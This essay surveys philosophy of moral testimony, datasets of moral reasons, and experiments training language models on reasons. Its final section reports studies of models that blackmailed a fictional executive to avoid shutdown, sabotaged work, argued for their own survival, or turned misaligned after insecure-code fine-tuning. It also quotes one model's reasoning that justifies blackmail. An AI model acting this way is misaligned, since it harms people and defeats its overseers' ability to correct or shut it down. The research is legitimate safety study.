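A sentence may still give somebody an ability. Hazlett describes the chef Jacques Pépin's method for testing meat. You touch your thumb lightly with your index finger and press the muscle below the thumb, which now feels like rare meat. Adding the other fingers one by one gives medium rare, medium and well done. According to Hazlett, anybody who hears this can test a steak correctly at the first attempt, so Hills is wrong to say that such control "comes from practice". But Pépin's listeners can already compare how firm things feel. He gives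 them a new use for that ability, and a moral explanation may work the same way.

### Transmission and propagation

In *Moral Testimony: Transmission versus Propagation* (2019), Hills distinguishes two methods of teaching. Transmission is ordinary learning from testimony and gives the learner second-hand knowledge. Propagation gives the learner first-hand knowledge, which can lead to the understanding that Hills thinks testimony usually can't pass on.

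Ben's friend could try either method. She could transmit what she knows by telling him that Ann was wrong to help with the curtains because they could have waited. If he believes her, his opinion is only as good as her judgement, because he has nothing else to support it.

To propagate it, she could keep the verdict to herself and ask Ben what would have happened to the curtains if Ann had left them until the morning, and what happened to the friend on the kerb. If he says that it is always fine to help people, she could ask whether Ann might have stayed to help with a crossword. He may end up agreeing with her, but because of the curtains and the suitcase, so he could keep agreeing even if he stopped trusting her.

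Hazlett thinks philosophers overlook exchanges like this because they picture testimony as one person saying something and another believing it. Explanations often involve comparisons, and both people may ask questions. For example, someone asks a father whether his daughter is an introvert, and he replies that she is the center of attention at dinner parties but finds them exhausting. Hazlett leaves moral understanding out of his discussion, but the conversation about the curtains resembles the father's. Whether it counts as testimony depends partly on how testimony is defined.

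### What the learner already has

Boyd argues that even a short remark can pass on understanding if the listener has the right background. In one example, Sarah knows that it is wrong to hit her sister because it hurts her. She hits her brother to get a toy, without thinking about his pain. Her mother tells her that hitting her brother is just as wrong as hitting her sister. Boyd thinks Sarah now understands why she shouldn't hit him, because she can connect the new verdict to a set of reasons she already has.

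Boyd calls testimony *cooperative* when what the listener already grasps contributes significantly to explaining and justifying the new belief. When it contributes only a little, as with Danielle, the testimony is predominantly deferential. For testimony to give understanding, the listener must trust the speaker and already grasp a closely related claim and the reasons for it. Boyd doesn't say exactly how closely related the claim must be, but Sarah's reasons for not hitting her sister wouldn't help her understand why she shouldn't lie to her brother.

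Sarah's mother gives a verdict and mentions a similar case, without stating a reason. On Boyd's account, Sarah gets more from this than Danielle gets from a full explanation. A pretrained language model may likewise get more from the bare label "wrong" than Ben gets from "wrong, because she broke a promise".

This also suggests a compromise between Hills and Sliwa. Understanding can combine information, which words can convey, with a grasp of how the information fits together, which takes abilities that words don't convey. Suppose a lecturer tells a student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. If the student already knows that ideas can belong to people, she grasps the connection just by making sense of the sentence. The lecturer's words are then enough to give her understanding, including the abilities Hills requires. A child who thinks that people can only steal objects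 would gain knowledge at most. The compromise seems right about easy cases, but it doesn't help Ben, who lacks the background that makes a case easy.

Boyd thinks Sarah relies on her mother's judgement, so her mother does more than give her something to reason from. If Sarah stopped trusting her mother, she would give up the belief about her brother and lose her understanding with it. Boyd accepts that in other cases people do work things out for themselves from what they are told. If a co-worker describes bad conditions at your company and you conclude that you must join the union, the conclusion is your own. Boyd also contrasts Sarah with a logic student who finds a proof after her professor suggests trying a proof by contradiction. The student would still understand the proof if she decided that the professor was a fool, so Boyd says the professor's remark caused her understanding but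 wasn't its source.

I doubt that Sarah would lose so much, since she has heard her brother cry.

She can see that it hurts him without trusting her mother. But if Boyd is right, her understanding is still partly second-hand, and the logic student is the better example of what Hills means by propagation. A teacher who wants pupils to judge for themselves should be glad if the teaching only causes their understanding and they don't have to rely on the teacher's word.

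Jones and Schroeter (2014) agree with Hills that virtue requires understanding, but they argue that people can pass moral reasons on to each other, and that someone who gets a reason second-hand can still be properly oriented towards it.

### Reasons in training data

These distinctions come from debates about people, so they apply to models only by analogy. The closest match to the Tortoise's notebook is a prompt. When a developer puts a reason in the prompt, the model's parameters don't change, and whether the model draws the right conclusion depends on what it could already do.

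Fine-tuning on the same text changes the parameters. Thousands of examples that go from a reason to a verdict make the model more likely to take that step, whereas the Tortoise is no more likely to draw the conclusion after accepting a thousand and one premises. In Hills's terms, the model practises drawing a verdict from a reason when the reason comes first, and supplying a reason for a verdict when the reason comes second. Carroll's regress therefore doesn't prove that a model can't learn to reason from text. But the practice may be too narrow, because if "counting on her" nearly always comes before "wrong", the model can learn that the words go together and still be unable to work out what to do about the crash.

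Fine-tuning on rationales also never makes the model rely on a reason of its own, because it predicts each of the annotator's words from the annotator's previous words. A developer could instead have the model write its own reason and verdict, and have someone correct them. If the model excuses Ann over the curtains because she was helping someone, the corrector might point out that the curtains could have waited. This is more like the friend's questions to Ben, since it deals with mistakes the learner actually makes. It works only if the corrector checks whether the reason supports the verdict, because rewarding whatever sounds thoughtful would train the model to sound thoughtful.

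Another option is to choose cases in which the same reason is present but the verdicts differ:

| Why Ann didn't come | Was her friend counting on her? | Was she helping someone? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was watching a film | yes | no | wrong |
| She stopped at a crash | yes | yes | not wrong |
| She was helping with curtains | yes | yes | wrong |
| The airline had cancelled the flight | no | no | not wrong |

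A learner that condemns Ann whenever her friend was counting on her will get the crash wrong, and one that excuses her whenever she was helping someone will get the curtains wrong. No rule that uses only these two considerations can fit all four verdicts, because the crash and the curtains have the same answers in both columns but different verdicts. The learner has to find another consideration, such as whether the help could have waited, or memorise the cases. Somebody has to know which cases to put side by side, as with Guarini's matched pairs of Jack and Jill.

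Corrected reasons and contrasting cases could count as propagation, since the learner has to work out how a reason bears on a case. Training a model to predict other people's reasons looks more like transmission, although it could be cooperative in Boyd's sense if pretraining had already supplied a related case. But propagation has to result in first-hand knowledge, and the format of the data doesn't determine whether it does. Similarly, the length of a discussion doesn't determine whether a pupil understands a reason or only learns the teacher's opinion.

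The question is partly empirical, and researchers have begun to run experiments that train models on reasons. A developer could train copies of one model on the same cases in different formats, then test each copy on a new case. In this case, Ann stays at home because her neighbour smells gas. A copy that had only learned to associate neighbours with weak excuses would call her decision wrong.

Boyd's point about trust suggests a further test. The developer could tell each copy that the annotators have withdrawn their verdict on the curtains without explanation. A copy with first-hand knowledge might become a little less sure, but it should still judge that Ann was wrong. A stubborn copy would do the same, so the developer should also tell each copy that the curtains were on fire and check whether it changes its verdict, as a copy that understood the reason should.

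## What do datasets of moral reasons record, and whose reasons are they?

To train one copy of a model on verdicts and another on verdicts with reasons, a developer first needs somebody to write the reasons. Researchers have been collecting moral reasons in bulk since about 2020. They ask for anything from ten-word rules to lists of values, and a model would get different practice from each.

### Rules of thumb

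For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gave crowd workers one-sentence situations and asked for one to five "rules of thumb" for each, with every rule judging a kind of action. The 104,000 situations came from short stories and from the titles of Reddit posts and advice columns. The workers wrote 292,000 rules, averaging about ten words each. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote that it is unacceptable to injure a person, that people should not steal, that it is bad to betray a friend, and that it is OK to want revenge.

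A rule of thumb is written in response to a particular case, but it has to make sense to someone who hasn't read the case, so it is a principle rather than a rationale. Workers wrote as if they were teaching a five-year-old how to behave. They had to avoid rules that were too specific ("Not tipping a cashier last Tuesday is rude") or too vague ("It's rude to be cheap").

The four rules about the punch don't settle whether it was wrong, and sometimes the rule is about someone else's conduct rather than the narrator's. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which the narrator reminds a coworker who crashed into the narrator's car to pay for the repair. The rule is that if you crash into someone's car, you should pay, and the recorded judgement, "You should", is about what the coworker owes. A learner still has to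 infer from this that the reminder is fine.

Forbes and colleagues use driving a friend to the airport as an example of a "good" action, by which they mean a fairly considerate one. A learner with only this rule would think Ann had only missed a chance to be nice. But staying in was wrong because she had promised to go, and a worker who saw only the title of a post about her evening might not know about the promise.

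In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) used the same format for chatbots. They put questions from Reddit to three chatbots and selected 38,000 answers with moral content. Three people each wrote a rule for each answer, which produced 99,000 distinct rules. When a chatbot said that it smokes marijuana to help its anxiety, one person wrote that breaking the law is wrong, and another wrote that people should be able to use any medical treatment that works. Each person also recorded whether the answer followed or broke their rule, which shows the learner how the rule applies to the case, and then wrote a better answer.

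### Stories with a right and a wrong turn

Crowd workers wrote *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) by starting from a norm and inventing a case to fit it. Each of the 12,000 stories has seven sentences: the norm, a situation, what the main character wants, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. In one, the norm is to keep pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He either walks her on the leash for an hour and she flops down exhausted, or lets her run loose and she jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control.

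The paired actions resemble Ann's film and Ann's crash, except that Ann breaks her promise both times and the crash excuses her. James follows the norm once and breaks it once, so the pair doesn't teach a learner when it would be all right to let the dog off the leash. Emelin and colleagues also left out controversial norms.

Another problem is that the consequences make the verdicts easy to predict. A small language model given only an action classified it as moral or immoral with 79% to 84% accuracy, depending on how the researchers chose the test stories. Adding the norm raised this to between 87% and 92%. Given just the action and its consequence, the model reached 98% to 99%, because workers had written happy endings for good actions and unhappy ones for bad actions. The researchers think this mostly reflects real life. But a model that learned to judge actions by their endings would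 classify Ann's action as moral if a neighbour happened to drive past and give her friend a lift.

### Lists of values

The reasons in *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) came from GPT-4. The researchers selected 31,000 situations that visitors had typed into the Delphi website and asked GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on each. The resulting dataset, ValuePrism, has 218,000 entries. In the entries for telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty counts against the lie and the friend's well-being counts in favour. Each entry also explains the connection to the situation in a sentence that Sorensen and colleagues call a "post-hoc rationale".

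Crowd workers checked a tenth of the data, and all three checkers approved 91% of the entries. When the researchers asked the workers to add anything missing, they did so only 0.35% of the time. The lists may have been nearly complete, or the workers may have overlooked gaps, since it is much easier to approve a list than to notice what it lacks.

### Newer collections

Some recent datasets record each person's verdict with that person's own reason. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum AITA, with 51,776 verdicts (about 32 per dilemma) and the comment explaining each one. For the UniMoral dataset, presented in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, Kumar and Jurgens (2025) asked people in six languages to choose between two actions and explain their choice and its consequence. Participants also rated how far their choice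 reflected following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and acting with good character. In each language, three people answered the full set of questions for each of 194 scenarios.

In another format, annotators mark the reason in the text itself. *MFTCXplain* (2025) criticises earlier collections of social media posts for attaching moral labels such as "fairness" or "loyalty" without any human explanation. In *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), experts assigned up to three ranked labels to each of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments and marked the shortest stretch of text that justified each label.

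*D2VBench* (2026) is a set of everyday value dilemmas. For each question, one annotator supplied plausible reasons for acting *against* widely shared values. The annotator wrote these excuses on request and needn't believe any of them.

### Which of Hills's abilities could they exercise?

Hills's six abilities are following an explanation, giving one, drawing a verdict from a reason, supplying a reason for a verdict, and doing each of the last two for a similar case. None of these datasets covers all six.

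| What the data record | Practice it could give | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb for a situation | Finding considerations that matter | An overall verdict when the rules conflict |
| A norm with a right and a wrong action | Drawing a verdict from a reason; supplying the reason | Cases in which the norm gives way |
| Values, rights and duties | Finding considerations; explaining how each bears on the act | An overall verdict |
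| One person's verdict and explanation | Supplying and explaining a reason; drawing the verdict, if the reason comes first | Planned changes to the case |
| Marked words in a text | Picking out the reason | Explaining it, or applying it elsewhere |

All but the last format give a learner statements to follow, but none tests whether the learner follows them. The biggest gap is that none of these designs has the same person judge a set of similar cases, such as the film, the crash, the curtains and the cancelled flight. A large dataset will contain some similar cases by accident, and someone could build such sets from the existing material, but they would then have to collect new verdicts and reasons.

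### Same verdict, different grounds

All this assumes that there is a reason to record. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who agree on a verdict also agree on the grounds for it, and whether models share those grounds. They chose 500 items from ETHICS, the dataset of bare verdicts, 100 from each of its five areas. They preferred items whose answer seemed to depend on moral considerations and not just on common sense or word-matching. Three people from a pool of five then labelled each item afresh and gave their grounds. Seven models did the same.

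For commonsense cases, people who judged an act wrong could tick one or more of ten principles: harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice, making amends, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respect. For duties, they classified an excuse as impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong, and could add principles if the case was a moral one. For justice, they chose among grounds such as "deserved" and "not deserved". The researchers also collected written reasons for the other two areas, but didn't include them in the comparison.

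To compare two people's lists of principles, $A$ and $B$, the researchers used the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of principles on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose three annotators agree that Ann was wrong to stay in. One ticks promise-keeping and harm, another ticks promise-keeping and respect, and the third ticks only promise-keeping. The first two share one of the three principles they ticked between them, so their overlap is 1/3. The third annotator's overlap with each of the others is 1/2, so the average over the three pairs is about 0.44.

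The human annotators' actual overlap on commonsense cases was 0.420, although they agreed with one another on 88.1% of final labels across all five areas. This contrast exaggerates the disagreement, because annotators had ten principles to choose from but only two labels. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all yes-or-no labels, while two people who each picked one principle at random, in proportion to how often the annotators used it, would have an overlap of only 0.2 to 0.3. An overlap of about 0.42 could mean that everyone cites the same main reason and some people add others, as in Ann's case. It could equally mean that people cite one principle each and choose the same one 42% of the time, which would be a much deeper disagreement.

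The three leading models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority on 88.3% to 88.9% of labels. The best of four open models matched it on 85.9%. The models' reasons matched less well. In the table, the rows for principles show the average overlap, and the other rows show the share of pairs that made the same choice. The last column includes the open models.

| Grounds | Person and person | Leading model and leading model | Person and model |
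|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, duties | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Status of the excuse, duties | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Grounds, justice | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The models differed from people only somewhat more than people differed from one another, and the leading models agreed with one another far more than people did. Models also differed from people in consistent ways. In the section on duties, people cited promise-keeping most, at 26.9% of mentions. Models cited it much less and cited harm, respect and justice instead. In commonsense cases, respect made up 25.7% of the leading models' mentions and 18.4% of people's.

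In one item, the question is "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the excuse is "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators labeled it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on how you pay a toll, but all the models labeled it morally wrong. Across the section on duties, people chose "irrelevant" 37.9% of the time, more often than any other status, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time.

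Machidon and colleagues describe this as moral overreach, meaning that the models respond to the theft instead of evaluating whether it excuses anything. In new cases, a model that rejects the excuse because theft is wrong might accept an equally irrelevant excuse that mentions nothing bad. But the models may also have interpreted "morally wrong" on the form as a comment on the speaker, and the researchers tried only one style of prompt.

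How closely a particular model matches human labels is also weak evidence of how closely it matches human grounds. Claude and Gemini had nearly the same score on labels, but Gemini's grounds were considerably further than Claude's from the human pattern. That pattern comes from five people who share a Central European background, and the distances might change with a different five. The researchers also don't claim that the grounds a model ticks produced its verdict.

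### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

That last caution also applies to the annotators. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach a moral verdict by intuition and then look for reasons to support it. If he is right, a worker who labels Ann's evening "wrong" and then gives a reason may be constructing a defence, without remembering how they reached the verdict.

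Haidt's best-known evidence comes from responses to a story about a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. As *Stranger than Fiction* recounts it, they use two forms of contraception, keep it a secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say it was wrong but struggle to say why, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding. They may mention psychological harm, though nobody in the story suffers any.

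The original study had only 30 participants, and the researchers never published it in a journal. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes how Haidt and two co-researchers gave students at the University of Virginia this story, one about cannibalism, and one about a man who must steal to save a loved one's life. The researchers expected the students to reason as usual about the theft but to be left speechless by the other two stories. The students also had to decide whether to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, whenever students gave a reason based on harm, the experimenter argued that it didn't apply, until they had no more to offer.

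Critics doubt that people believed the story was harmless. Someone who thinks the siblings might have been hurt has a reason, even if the experimenter rejects it. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Just wrong?* that a team led by Edward Royzman offered participants possible reasons based on harm or social norms, and that many endorsed them. Once the team excluded those people from the analysis, dumbfounding effectively disappeared.

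But agreeing with a reason someone suggests doesn't show that you already held it. In earlier work, McHugh's team estimated that Royzman's test wrongly excluded people at a rate of 50%. A stricter test brought this rate below 10%, and some participants were still dumbfounded.

McHugh and colleagues then looked outside the West. Participants judged a scenario, read three counterarguments, and then said either that there was nothing wrong with it, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Only the last answer counted as dumbfounded. Across four scenarios, 50% of 42 Chinese students and 49% of 181 Indian participants gave that answer at least once. In a sample of 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, between 9% and 19% gave it for any one scenario. Indian participants gave it most often for the trolley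 problem (26%), even though that case offers many reasons to cite.

In every scenario and every sample, however, more people said they had a valid reason than said they had none. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Haidt's claim, that a substantial minority of people sometimes hold a verdict without having a reason ready. This is still a problem for datasets, because if an annotation form requires a reason, these people will supply one too, and it will look like the others.

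*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers an explanation in which people learn moral verdicts much as a model learns from bare labels. People repeatedly hear that incest is wrong but rarely discuss why, so they learn a very firm verdict and little about the reasons for it. In 2016, for example, a committee in Scotland took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. If this explanation is right, people who learn mainly from verdicts can become confident in their judgments without being able to explain them.

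### Arguing for the opposite view

Dumbfounded people admit that they have no reason, but in experiments on choice blindness, people give reasons for choices they never made. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of these experiments, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding the photograph. In three of the 15 rounds, a card trick left them holding the photograph of the face they had rejected. They failed to notice 87% of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

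Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried something similar with moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some rated general principles and others rated current issues. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper with the original wording of two statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and uncovered the opposite wording, with the ratings still in place. Someone who had wanted to forbid mass surveillance of email now seemed to have said that governments should be allowed to do it. The experimenters then asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

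Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, including those they mentioned only when the experimenters revealed the trick, but 69% of participants accepted at least one. They missed 31% of the reversals even when they had given extreme ratings of 1 or 9. Independent raters, who didn't know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations and found that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once.

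The experimenters restated each altered answer as a question ("so you do agree that…?"), and some people may have found it awkward to object. But the experimenters had promised not to judge anyone's opinions, and many participants did much more than politely agree.

The result fits Haidt's view that people can produce reasons on demand. But Hall and colleagues point out that if gut feelings drive moral verdicts, as Haidt holds, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. They suggest that arguing plays a larger role in moral judgement than theories based on feeling allow. According to the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, most of the evidence that people reason towards a favoured conclusion concerns their views of themselves, but some concerns moral judgements.

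The recorded reasons can still be good ones. "Her friend was counting on her" explains why Ann was wrong even if the annotator thought of it only after giving the verdict. A developer who wants a model to learn why acts are wrong can use any correct reason. The origin of a reason matters more to a developer who wants to predict how annotators will judge new cases. If an annotator condemned Ann out of dislike for people who watch films all evening, a developer who relies on her stated reason about the friend on the kerb will wrongly predict her verdict in the case of the curtains.

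### The case for recording only the verdict

Suppose three annotators all label Ann's choice to watch the film "wrong". One thinks promises must always be kept, another cares only about the friend left on the kerb, and the third thinks Ann was disrespectful. If the dataset records only one of these reasons, it will attach the other two annotators' verdicts to a view they don't hold.

People can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the reasons for it, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. Judges on the same court can agree on who should win a case but disagree about the theory that explains it, and people can want to protect an endangered species for its own sake or for the medicines it might provide. Sunstein thinks such agreement is often good because it lets people with different deep commitments settle practical questions together. On this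 view, labelling only the verdict is a form of restraint, because it records what people share and leaves out a reason that may be a rationalisation or one faction's opinion.

The makeup of the annotators gives this argument some support. Of the 137 people who worked on the rules of thumb for Forbes and colleagues, 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Ziems and colleagues found that only 25% of their workers leaned conservative. The liberal workers put more weight on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity, while the conservative workers valued all five more evenly. UniMoral shows differences between languages. Spanish speakers, for instance, leaned towards the good of the majority, and Russian speakers towards duty. *Morality in The Mundane* found that the reasons in AITA comments varied with the commenter's other interests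 and with the poster's gender. When women wrote about safety, commenters were more likely to bring up appearance.

Verdicts come from the same people and have the same biases, so the argument holds only if reasons are more partisan than verdicts. The comparison by Machidon and colleagues suggests they are, though the evidence is weaker than the gap between 0.881 and 0.420 implies.

### Recording the disagreement

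A developer can avoid choosing one faction's reason by recording several. The entries about the white lie and the marijuana smoker already do this, and each dilemma in the AITA collection comes with dozens of people's reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in those comments into 60 kinds. The ten most common made up 35.2% of people's mentions, compared with 81.6% when language models explained their own verdicts on the same dilemmas. A developer who had a model write the reasons would probably lose some of the variety found in people's reasons. The measurement itself depended partly on a model, because the researchers extracted the values with a program trained on GPT-4's lists of values.

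Collecting many reasons doesn't guarantee that they cover both sides. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) found that, for most situations in AITA posts, all the rules of thumb supported the same side. The researchers filled the gap by reversing the judgement words, for example by changing "it is okay" to its opposite. The reversed rules state the opposing verdict but don't record anyone's reason for holding it.

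A dataset is also more useful if it records who gave each reason. Kumar and Jurgens had each participant in the longer version of their study judge seven scenarios and complete questionnaires about moral and cultural values. A learner could use these responses to infer that one person usually puts rules first while another looks at consequences. From anonymous lists like GPT-4's, a learner can pick up that honesty and kindness conflict, but not how any particular person would weigh them.

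Recording several reasons for the same verdict also shows where the agreement will break down. The three annotators who condemned Ann over the film will probably split over the cancelled flight. The one who thinks promises are binding whatever happens will say she should have gone to the airport, and the one who cares only about the friend will say she could stay at home. A developer who has their reasons, and not just three identical labels, can anticipate this split and decide what the model should do. Sunstein's judges can leave the theory unfinished and wait for the next case, but a model has to answer as soon as somebody asks about the flight.

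## Do models behave better when trained on reasons as well as right answers?

In 2025 and 2026, several groups came close to training one copy of a model on verdicts alone and another on the same verdicts with reasons. Changing only the reasons is hard, because an answer with better reasons is usually better in other ways too.

### Refusing to blackmail Kyle

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies misbehaved in agentic misalignment tests. These are staged scenarios in which a model acting for a company can do something unethical to protect itself or its goal. In one, the model reads in the company's email that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him.

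*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of these three behaviors. The researchers had Claude invent tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They collected responses, used another model to discard any in which the assistant chose the unethical option, and fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the rest. Every transcript showed an assistant resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests, but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%.

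They then collected new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The instruction told the assistant what to care about, such as honesty or working within the rules. The researchers again kept only responses that showed good conduct, and they deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned from the responses without seeing it. With the best instruction, misconduct fell to about 3%. Dataset size doesn't seem to explain this, because the results were similar when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

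The sample responses they publish suggest what did change. In one from the weaker data, an AI that assesses damage to ships refuses to sabotage a rival system because that "would compromise my integrity", but it spends most of its response on the rival's safety record. In one from the stronger data, an AI refuses to alter performance figures, which it calls falsification, then goes through its obligations one by one and decides to document the problem and use the proper channels. Both responses give a moral reason, so the experiment compares a little ethical reasoning with a lot of it, which isn't quite the same as comparing verdicts alone with verdicts plus reasons.

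Kutasov and colleagues turned off extended thinking, the separate step-by-step text that a model can write before it answers, so all the reasoning was in text meant for the user. The results therefore don't show what training on extended thinking would do. In the stronger sample, the explanation comes before the decision, so a model trained on it practices using reasons to reach a verdict as well as stating them.

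### Giving advice and acting on it

In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The user has a reasonable goal and could reach it by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. In one transcript, the user protects a power grid from hackers and wants automatic defences to do more without human approval. Claude won't recommend a threshold for acting without approval. It asks why an automatic response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, suggests letting the system act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse, and says that the decision should involve the company's operations staff, its leadership and possibly regulators.

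This data is out-of-distribution for the tests because it shows the model advising a person who has to act, whereas in the tests the model has to act itself. Even so, training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of cases modelled on the tests.

| Data used for fine-tuning | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None of these datasets | none | 22% |
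| Test-like cases, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases, good conduct with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

This is like someone who practises advising friends about promises and then starts keeping her own. On Dishaw's account of moral understanding, we need this kind of check on behaviour as well as advice, because his hedge fund manager could have given excellent advice about the price of medicines and still raised his own prices.

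Before the training, the model could sound a lot like that manager. In one quoted passage, it writes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" and does it anyway, because its main goal is to serve American interests and it can't do that if it is shut down. After the advice training, it considers five options, including blackmail and spreading the gossip to Kyle's superiors, and decides to comply with the shutdown. It writes that an AI that would blackmail people to survive is the kind people should shut down. These passages, which the researchers chose as illustrations, suggest that the earlier model had the relevant moral label but gave it too little weight.

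The model trained on advice also did better outside the three tests. On an automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, it had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on 30 and 85 million tokens of test-like cases. A low score on the original tests can therefore be misleading if a developer has trained on cases like them. Those tests also don't cover every failure that matters. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four others in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

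### What changed besides the reasons

The best instruction told the assistant to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception, stay within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. These norms almost describe how to pass the tests. A model that had learned only to let humans decide would not blackmail Kyle, even if it didn't understand why blackmail is wrong. The combined instruction worked better than instructions that stated just one norm, such as honesty or transparency, perhaps because the responses contained more reasoning or because they expressed more of the right norms.

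The advice experiment has a similar problem. To make that dataset, Claude drafted a dilemma, improved it, answered it after being encouraged to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view. Without the final rewrite, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than with no training. Keeping the rewrite but skipping the step that improved the dilemmas raised the rate only to 2%.

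This rules out the simple explanation that reading about a wide range of dilemmas was enough. But Claude had been told to respect the constitution when it wrote the first drafts of the answers, so they presumably contained some ethical reasoning too. Rewriting them could have improved the reasons, the advice, the tone, or how closely all of these fitted the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. The experiments support the weaker conclusion that demonstrations of the same outward behaviour can differ greatly in what they teach.

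Training changes that don't add reasons can also help. In a separate experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat training. The model never needed the tools and the users' requests stayed the same, but its conduct in the tests improved faster. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes training that directly rewards beneficial traits, and reports that the good behaviour carried over to other subjects and to hostile prompts.

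### Swapping one reason for another

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on small models in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, keeping the recommendation and replacing the reason. They had GPT-4.1 answer everyday questions about topics such as pest control, food and pets, then rewrite its answers to make concern for animals more explicit. A third version kept the practical recommendation from the rewritten answer but replaced the concern for animals with ordinary practical reasons.

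On 200 new prompts, models trained on either of the first two versions showed more concern for animals than models trained on the practical reasons. They didn't dwell on the subject excessively, and they answered questions about code normally. But the score measured how much concern the answers expressed, so a model that had learned to write about animal suffering would score well even if it recommended the same mousetrap as before.

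Reasons also strengthened a bad trait, so a reason apparently doesn't have to be good to help behaviour spread. De la Fuente and Conmy trained models to argue against being shut down, for example by saying that the company would lose their knowledge of unfinished work. The models trained with the most explicit reasons argued hardest for their own survival in 36 new scenarios. One of them, acting as a university help desk during an account migration, repeatedly recommended that the university keep it running when the user only wanted a short note about an incident.

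A third experiment had nothing to do with morality, but it had a control that the others lack. The researchers trained a model on maths problems with the final answer in a box, and checked whether it would also box its answers to other questions, such as what to buy as a gift. These are the results:

| Sentence added to each training response | Boxed answers outside maths |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
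| "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| A remark that the question is one of a larger set | 62.5% |

The sentence about boxes states a principle without justifying it, since it describes what the model always does but not why. The remark about a larger set doesn't mention boxes, but it produced about three-fifths of the improvement. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5%, and the researchers can't explain any of them. So someone who adds a reason to training data and sees better behaviour can't assume that the reason's content was responsible. *Teaching Claude Why* doesn't include a comparison with such filler.

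The results also depend on which model writes the reasons. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers about animals and shutdown, the trained models showed the traits more strongly than when the small model rewrote them itself, but they lost more accuracy on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by having Claude write the data for Claude.

### The same code for a different purpose

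In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models also began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. Some of them promoted anti-human views. But this misbehaviour didn't appear when the user in the training data asked for the same insecure code for an educational purpose.

Unlike the reasons in the advice data, which are part of the answer, the stated purpose is part of the request, and it changes what the assistant is doing. Giving someone dangerous code without warning is a betrayal, but giving it to someone who asked for an example of dangerous code is helpful. The purpose changes the verdict, as the last clause does between Ann's film and Ann's crash. The control shows that a model can learn different things from the same output depending on why the output appears to be there, so fine-tuning isn't simple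 copying. It doesn't show that explaining a fixed verdict improves learning, because the verdict here changes with the purpose.

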